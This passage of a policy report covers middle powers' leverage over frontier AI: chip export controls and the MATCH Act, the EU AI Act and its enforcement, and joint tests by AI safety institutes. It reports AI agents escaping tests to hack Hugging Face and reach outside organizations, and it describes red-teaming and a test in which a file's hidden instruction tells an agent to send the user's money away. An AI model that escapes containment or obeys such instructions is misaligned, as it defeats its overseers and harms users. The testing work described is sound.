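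Washington may also resist groups that it doesn't lead. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling countries that joining Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. Brookings sees this as a possible obstacle to independent cooperation among middle powers. It isn't clear whether the department sent the letter.

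If all the members of a coalition of democracies required the same safety evaluations, a developer couldn't avoid them by moving from Finland to Canada, as it could if only Finland required them. But it could still move to the UAE, which would be outside the coalition and can build data centers faster than any member.

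## The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as suppliers of chip technology

The UAE has to keep buying American-designed chips, but American companies can't get those chips made without suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Outside the United States and China, these four countries have the most power to stop others from building advanced AI. So far they have used it mainly against China, usually at the request of the United States.

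### Why each supplier is hard to replace

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns with light onto silicon wafers coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the densest chips require. It also dominates the market for immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. These machines can make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer prints the finest layers in several passes, but this is slower and more expensive.

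China has immersion lithography machines but no EUV ones. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The best process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

ASML also keeps some control over machines after it sells them. China has imported hundreds of its immersion machines, which need constant servicing from the company, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) by the Vandenberg Coalition, an American group that favors tighter controls. Unlike a ban on chip sales, which leaves existing chips running, a ban on servicing would gradually disable machines already in Chinese plants.

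Taiwan's position depends on TSMC. As of January 2026, 94% of American imports of graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells, came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an economics consultancy. TSMC has committed $165 billion to plants in Arizona, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that only one of the six planned was operating in early 2026.

South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers stack memory chips on top of one another and connect the stack to the processor with thousands of tiny wires. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Chinese versions are about two generations behind.

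Japanese companies lead in many of the materials and machines that every advanced chip plant needs, though none is as dominant as ASML or TSMC. They supply most of the light-sensitive coating for wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it for EUV printing. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines. A slight impurity can ruin a batch, so chipmakers test a new material for months before using it and rarely change suppliers.

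None of the four could make an AI chip alone. *AI Supply Chains*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, points out that no region has a complete chip supply chain.

### How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in 2020 that American officials first looked for a legal way to stop the sale. American rules then covered a foreign machine bound for China only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's machine fell short. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead lobbied the Dutch government, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. The Dutch government later declined to renew the license, and ASML never shipped the machine.

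The dispute moved on to immersion machines after October 2022, when the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking tools to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government criticized the American restrictions but introduced its own, requiring ASML to get a license from September 2023 to export its more advanced immersion machines.

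In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models of ASML chipmaking machine to advanced Chinese plants, however little American content the machines had. The claim applied only if the exporting country did not control those models itself. The Netherlands introduced its own control in September 2024, so ASML applied to The Hague for those licenses instead of Washington. American pressure continued that November, when Congress demanded details of ASML's exports to China. This led to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), a set of questions in the Dutch lower house.

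In return, the Netherlands mainly kept control over these decisions. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Diffusion Rule, issued a month later, would have let the Netherlands buy AI chips freely, along with 17 other allies, including South Korea and Taiwan. There may also have been private concessions, since the Dutch government refuses to discuss the talks, citing diplomatic confidentiality. But there is no public sign that it asked for influence over how the United States regulates AI developers.

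### The MATCH Act

The latest American demand would leave The Hague much less room. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April, and the House has its own version. The Senate text works in steps:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese plants that the law covers. The list must include all immersion machines.
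- American diplomats press each allied supplier to refuse exports and servicing that the law targets.
- After 150 days, the departments certify whether each ally has complied. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
- If an ally has not complied, the Commerce Department applies American controls to its companies' equipment and servicing.

In 2019, ASML's machine had too little American content for Washington to block its sale. The MATCH Act would cover machines with any American content, and even those without American parts if they contain a chip presumably made with American technology. If an ally later weakened its own controls, the Commerce Department would have to reimpose the American ones. The Netherlands could still choose whether Dutch or American officials enforced the restrictions, but would have little say over what the restrictions were.

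The bill also defines a chokepoint with unusual precision. Equipment qualifies if no country of concern, such as China, makes enough of it to meet 75% of those countries' demand, at a quality that chipmakers elsewhere would accept as readily as the market leader's. By this measure, a supplier would lose its power over China once Chinese machines met both the quantity and quality thresholds.

The Dutch government has fought the U.S. semiconductor export control bill for months. In June, Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). By November the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the bill, and Congress was negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defense bill. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor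 export control bill* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma thought this made adoption much more likely and called removing the chip bill his main priority.

*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) quotes the minister telling parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." He said his government would ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it became law. The European Commission and several large EU countries backed the Dutch campaign at the end of November (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, 2026).

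ASML could face pressure from Beijing too. Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) describes a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with effects outside their own territory. One countermeasure is a list of organizations that help carry out such laws. If ASML stopped servicing machines in China to comply with American law, China could put it on that list.

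### What the power to deny is worth

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from others, to model a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade between the two countries. The ratio indicates which country would suffer more but not how much either would lose, and the United States could lose a great deal if Taiwan stopped shipping chips.

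Memory is the best example of how denying a country chip technology affects its AI development. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 510,000 of them depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, mostly Samsung stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, plus some smuggled memory. Another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 use slower memory that China can make itself. The chips with foreign memory are mostly the more powerful 910C, so they provide roughly two fifths of the year's computing power.

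| Year | Huawei's memory supply | Output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled | 880,000 | just under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028 | Chinese, plus ten times as much smuggled | about 11 million | about 11% |

Epoch AI considers the last row implausible because that much smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a separate estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The two estimates use different baselines, but both show a very large gap.

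The memory chokepoint will probably weaken first. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold, partly because SMIC can't make chips as dense as Nvidia's without EUV machines. South Korea's influence over Chinese AI may therefore decline this decade, while Dutch and Taiwanese influence lasts longer.

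These figures measure power over China, most of it American. American export controls cut China off from new Korean memory in December 2024. To change how frontier models are tested, a supplier state would need influence over American developers, and gaining it would mean threatening to withhold chips or machines from its most important ally.

### Why suppliers have not used it to set safety rules

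No supplier state appears to have made a sale conditional on AI safety measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The Dutch policy is the best documented. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), the Dutch government describes its controls as "surgical" and aimed at national security risks, non-proliferation and undesirable end uses. It decides license applications case by case under EU law. Dangerous AI could conceivably count as an undesirable end use, but the government doesn't mention it. The closest precedent is the US Diffusion Rule, whose conditions on data center operators never took effect.

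Supplier countries have difficulty influencing AI safety rules partly because their companies are several steps removed from AI developers. ASML sells a machine to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to Microsoft, which rents computing power to a developer. A Dutch condition on model testing would have to pass through each of those contracts, and the same machine might also print chips for phones. TSMC and the Korean memory companies are closer to the developer, but they don't deal with most of its activities either. The cloud company, which is usually American, can see who rents the chips.

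Suppliers also lose revenue when they deny access to their technology. China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026. The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Cutting off TSMC or Intel to influence American AI policy would deprive ASML of some of its best customers.

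The United States could retaliate through the supply chain. ASML's EUV machines use light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, so an American ban on exporting them would disrupt ASML's production. All four governments also rely on the United States for defense. Taiwan buys American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. South Korea and Japan host American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. If Taiwan stopped chip exports to win an AI testing requirement, it would risk losing American support that it might need to survive a Chinese attack.

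China could also retaliate. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths the industry needs. China has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, though RIETI notes that these restrictions had not directly reduced chip production.

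Acting together would spread these costs, but the suppliers are competitors. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that if American companies lost all semiconductor trade with China, they would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, EU companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion and Japanese companies $12 billion. Long's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wants to keep export controls to a minimum, and a complete break is an extreme case. Even so, suppliers plausibly have an incentive not to act together, because if one country attaches conditions to its sales, companies elsewhere can take some of its customers. This matters less for EUV machines, which only one company makes.

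In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed, and South Korea responded by developing its own supplies. The suppliers also have different interests in the MATCH Act, whose countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China. This exemption would protect Samsung and SK Hynix but not ASML's sales to Chinese companies.

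The four suppliers have no obvious forum for agreeing on conditions. The Dutch government discusses export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology. Wassenaar decides by consensus among members that include Russia but not Taiwan. Maremonti, in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, finds that Europe and Taiwan have complementary strengths but have largely overlooked joint planning for disruptions.

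U.S. policy gives these countries little reason to sacrifice more. While Congress considered forcing allies to stop servicing older machines, the administration was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### The case for using it anyway

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie recommend chokepoints in nearly every scenario, mainly to keep access to American models. ASML could in principle give the Netherlands a stronger claim than Australia has to the next model like Mythos. But continued access to a model doesn't give a country influence over its safeguards, and the June 2026 order didn't spare any supplier state.

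Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) proposes four strategies for middle powers that want more control over AI:

- **Specialize:** dominate one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan do, and use it to bargain. Governments should concentrate investment in one or two areas and be able to block foreign takeovers. Britain, for example, let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014.
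- **Align:** commit to one superpower in exchange for technology and investment, as the UAE has done. The country should put the terms in writing and keep a way out.
- **Share:** pool money, computing power and regulation with other countries, as EU members do, and bargain together.
- **Hedge:** combine several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, for example, but also develops Japanese-language models for its government.

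Chatham House focuses mainly on whether a country can obtain AI and decide how to use it. It advises specialist countries to offer their abilities to frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. A government could also ask for other rights in such a deal, such as testing a model before release or receiving reports of serious incidents.

Alignment is the least promising strategy for influencing safety rules, since Chatham House warns that a junior partner may have to adopt the superpower's standards. Hedging makes it easier to leave a supplier, which could help in bargaining, but countries that hedge still have to choose among models that others made. Sharing suits the supplier states best, because a group is harder to isolate or punish than one country. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act uses this approach, with the European Commission,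 Germany and France helping to resist American demands. So far, the campaign aims to protect sales and national authority over exports.

The MATCH Act might let suppliers ask for more. The Senate text describes a diplomatic agreement as the best way to achieve matching controls and directs the administration to consider "positive incentives" for allies, without specifying any. In exchange for restricting immersion machines, the Netherlands or Japan could ask for early access to frontier models for its own testers, warnings about serious incidents, or consultation before Washington cuts off a model again. The United States would give up much less by granting these requests than by relaxing chip controls, and the suppliers would gain some influence over safety. The Dutch government's public position, however, is that Congress should drop the bill.

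## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The four supplier states can withhold technology that American companies need, but they have few direct dealings with AI developers. The European Union (EU) has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, but it can influence developers directly by setting conditions for selling to its about 450 million consumers. Its AI Act contains some of the world's most demanding binding rules on advanced models.

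### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act entered into force in 2024 and mostly regulates AI according to how it is used, with strict requirements for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Since August 2025, these rules have applied to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

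Every such company must document its model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among these risks, so the category includes catastrophic risk. Under *Article 55* of the Act, developers of these models must, among other things:

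- test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, whether these come from developing, selling or using the model;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

A model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 of these operations a second during training, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about a month. A cluster of 200,000, the size of Colossus in March 2025, would take a day and a half. The Commission can also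 add a model to the category on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires testing and risk reduction but does not specify how much of either is enough. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to fill this gap, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs it promises to write down its method for managing severe risks, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on the model.

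The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign, saying the code set Europe "down the wrong path". TechInformed, which reported both objections, also noted that no Chinese company had signed.

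A company that hasn't signed the code of practice must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. Signatories may face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the code's legal force is weak, because only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and none exist yet for general-purpose models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The EU has also dropped the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. The most detailed safety requirements therefore bind only the companies that chose to accept them.

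### One American model, step by step

A developer in San Francisco that has signed the code and plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice should therefore normally arrive before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk and the Commission adds it to a public list.

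The developer then tests whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and whether it resists human control. The developer adds safeguards, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office. It doesn't need a license and can start selling the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

Three months later, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital network in Lyon. The developer has to report this without undue delay, and under the code it has at most five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office could ask for documents, run its own tests on the model, or require better safeguards. If none of that worked, it could restrict sales or have the developer withdraw the model.

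If the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission could also fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its turnover were €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Article 101 also allows fines for failing to provide information the Commission requests (European Commission, *Article 101*) or refusing it access to the model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

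### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer can avoid most of these rules by not releasing its model in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images. It blamed unpredictable regulation, although its dispute was mainly about data protection law.

A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose far more by leaving the market than by paying one maximum fine. Delay is a more credible threat, because a company that launches in Europe three months late loses much less. Much of the harm from a delay would fall on European businesses and hospitals, especially if the model were good at finding security flaws and attackers elsewhere were already using it to exploit them.

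According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as being on the market under the Commission's guidelines even if the company uses it only internally. That use must either be essential to a product the company sells to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that kept its best model to itself but used it to run a service for European customers might still have to comply. The rule doesn't clearly cover a model that the company uses only for research.

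If a Chinese developer published a dangerous open-weight model, the Commission could order a recall, but people in Europe would already have copies.

EU authorities also have no dependable access to the most restricted models. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that from August developers would have to grant access to models where necessary. But the American order that month barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which would include Commission officials testing them in Brussels. Under another such order, a developer would have to break either European or American law, and would probably follow the American order and withdraw the model from Europe.

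### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

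The European Commission explains on its help page that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers only if these fail. But on September 1 the Commission said it had already requested information from more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked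 how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. So far it has not announced a fine or ordered anyone to change a model.

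Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during testing. The companies' best argument is that a test inside a laboratory is research. But Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks from developing a systemic-risk model as well as from selling it. Officials could argue that a developer assessed those risks poorly if its test ended in the hacking of outside organizations. This reading is more natural if the model was already on the European market or a version of it was about to be. If the companies' view prevails, the Act will barely regulate the period before release, when some of the most dangerous accidents can happen.

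The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models.

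American pressure makes enforcement riskier. In 2025 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. In July 2026, after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The same month, researchers and civil society groups asked the Commission to use its new powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

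### What better algorithms do to a compute threshold

A compute threshold can apply before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability took 10^26 operations to reach in 2024, and better algorithms cut the requirement by two thirds each year. Reaching it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026, just above the EU's threshold, and about 4 × 10^24 in 2027, well below it.

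Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggests this has already happened to some higher thresholds. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses that threshold to define a frontier model, and the Diffusion Rule would have used it to control model weights.

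The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, so it would still cover a Claude model trained with, for example, 6 × 10^25. Kaplan's statement doesn't indicate whether any of the 2026 models fell below the EU threshold. According to the statement, public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether a developer should have notified the Commission.

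The Act allows for this problem. The threshold only creates a presumption, and a model trained with less computing still counts if tests show high-impact capabilities. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. But no single number works well for long. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, because more unremarkable models exceed it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because powerful models can be trained with less computing. Judging models by their abilities avoids this conflict, but the AI Office then has to find and test the right models, and only a few dozen of its staff work on safety.

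### Rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues compared the EU's rules with those of 19 other jurisdictions: Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Israel and the UAE in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Australia. None of the 19 hosts a frontier developer, but all have some influence as markets, regional powers or regulators.

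Five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites until July 30, 2026, and put the results for each jurisdiction to outside experts. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and drafts that define general-purpose AI or address its specific risks. They then sorted the individual provisions into four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society;
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them;
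- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

For each provision, they recorded who has to act and whether it is legally binding. They also recorded when a complete search of an area found nothing, so that a country with no rule wasn't confused with one that nobody had checked.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The EU was the only jurisdiction with binding rules in all four areas and the only one that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. South Korea also has binding risk assessment duties that apply to developers across the economy. Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria have drafted similar duties but not passed them. South Africa had no qualifying provisions after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April.

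Elsewhere, most rules apply to organizations that existing regulators already supervised, such as online platforms and banks. Bans target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a model can do, so they usually apply only after someone has misused it. Of the provisions on risk assessment, 46% make a public authority responsible for the assessment, and none of these clearly requires one before release. Britain accounts for a third of these provisions.

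France and Germany have little national law on general-purpose AI, and neither has its own rule on reporting serious incidents. Through the EU, however, both helped write rules that bind OpenAI. So did Estonia and Malta, which have much smaller economies.

The study's sample isn't random, so its percentages don't describe middle powers in general. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act and acknowledge that this favors the EU. They counted written provisions without examining how regulators apply them, and they left out defense and national security.

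The study's definition of a frontier developer also depends on compute. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of training compute put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below that. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below it too. The study probably still sorted the countries correctly, since a developer needs only one model above the threshold to qualify, and Mistral and Cohere trail the leading American companies. But the threshold separates those two companies from Anthropic less clearly than it seems to.

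### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, the policy writer who doubted that allied democracies would build a frontier model together, also doubts that they can regulate one. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, using middle powers' domestic laws to constrain frontier developers was always marginal and is now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcement against American developers is politically fragile. Europe's earlier technology rules spread abroad when few people were paying attention, but AI now gets a great deal of attention. The US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity and won't let international agreements bind it. Leicht concludes that middle powers should instead regulate how people and companies use AI.

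Leicht's earlier essay *The Awareness Gap* argued that middle powers badly need to import American chips and models and have little to bargain with. If that is right, a regulator that makes launching models in Europe slower and more expensive may be harming Europe.

The delays are the weakest part of the case, because they affected the high-risk rules, not those for frontier models. The better reply is that rules on use can't control what a model is capable of, which its developer largely determines during training. Every product built on the model inherits those abilities. A law on how hospitals use AI does nothing about a model that can help design a pathogen. If middle powers regulate only use, the United States and China will decide alone what developers must do before release.

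This reply works only if European rules change how developers build models, which researchers dispute. The EU's data protection law spread because companies found it cheaper to rebuild their systems once than to run two versions, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph, who argues that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. Iradukunda answers that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign will follow them worldwide to avoid the cost of maintaining separate versions.

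Both could be right about different safeguards. Removing cyberattack material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, changes the model for everyone. The classifiers around Fable 5 are separate from the model, so a company could in principle make them stricter in Paris than in Chicago. European rules should therefore have the most effect outside Europe when they cover training, testing and security against theft, and the least when they cover filters and paperwork. Christoph makes a similar exception for frontier models, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

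Leicht's point about political fragility is harder to answer. The Commission seems to doubt that European law is enough, since it is also seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. American developers have signed the code and answered questions, which required relatively little of them. If the Commission now orders OpenAI or Anthropic to change how it tests models, and Washington threatens tariffs in response, member states' governments will have to decide how much economic harm they would accept to keep the rules.

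## The international network of AI safety institutes

The European Union can fine a developer that refuses to let officials examine its model. Most governments have no such law, and some have set up AI safety institutes that depend on developers' cooperation. The ten members of the international network, including the EU through its AI Office, have worked together since they met in San Francisco in November 2024. Testing expertise costs far less than a frontier data center, so it is one of the few assets a country with little compute could realistically build.

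### What an institute does and what it needs

An AI safety institute tests whether advanced models can do dangerous things, tries to get past their safeguards, and reports the results to its government and often to the developer. The British institute focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

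Some of this work requires versions of a model that the public never sees. When the British institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse harmful requests, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. This access lets testers measure a model's knowledge of pathogens directly and see why the monitor caught one attack and missed another, while outsiders with an ordinary subscription would have to guess.

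France's national institute for AI evaluation has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, compute, access or expertise. Compute is probably the easiest of these to get. In one of the network's cybersecurity exercises, testers gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. Cybench, one of the two sets of tasks, has 40 tasks, so a model could use at most a billion tokens on it, which would cost $5,000 at $5 per million tokens. Repeating the test under many settings multiplies the cost, but it remains tiny compared with that of training a frontier model.

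Skilled staff are harder to find, because the people who are best at breaking a model's safeguards can also work for AI companies. Institutes can't buy early access to a closed model, because its developer decides who may test it before release.

### Ten members and three joint tests

The network's members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) lists them without explaining how another country could join, and the list was the same in July 2026. Kenya is the only African member. China is not a member, nor is any country from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

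Washington's stated aims make it hard to imagine China joining. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the institute takes part to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence". India's absence is more puzzling. The network planned to continue its discussions at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, and its tests have covered the Indian languages Hindi and Telugu, with staff from other countries' institutes providing the expertise.

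The network has run three joint testing exercises:

| Results published | Led by | Models | What the members tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | school mathematics, reading comprehension and a benchmark in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | safeguards in ten languages, and hacking ability |
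| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | six models, unnamed | fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking ability |

The 2024 pilot checked whether three teams testing the same model would get the same results. The tests were so easy that the institutes expected to learn little from the scores themselves. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams' scores on school mathematics problems differed, with the American team getting 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output differently and set different limits on how long it could reason. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

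In the reading comprehension test, the American team let the model reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean one and 73.3 in the British one. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, only the American score would have triggered them.

In February 2025 the members focused on testing AI models in different languages. They translated 6,000 prompts, asked two open-weight models to help with crimes and privacy violations, among other things, and had another AI model grade the answers. People who spoke the languages checked the grades and found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) also reports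 that sharing the British institute's free Inspect software made the hacking results much easier to compare.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. Singapore ran the tests with simulated tools, and then two AI models and human speakers of each language tested judged what the agent had done (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

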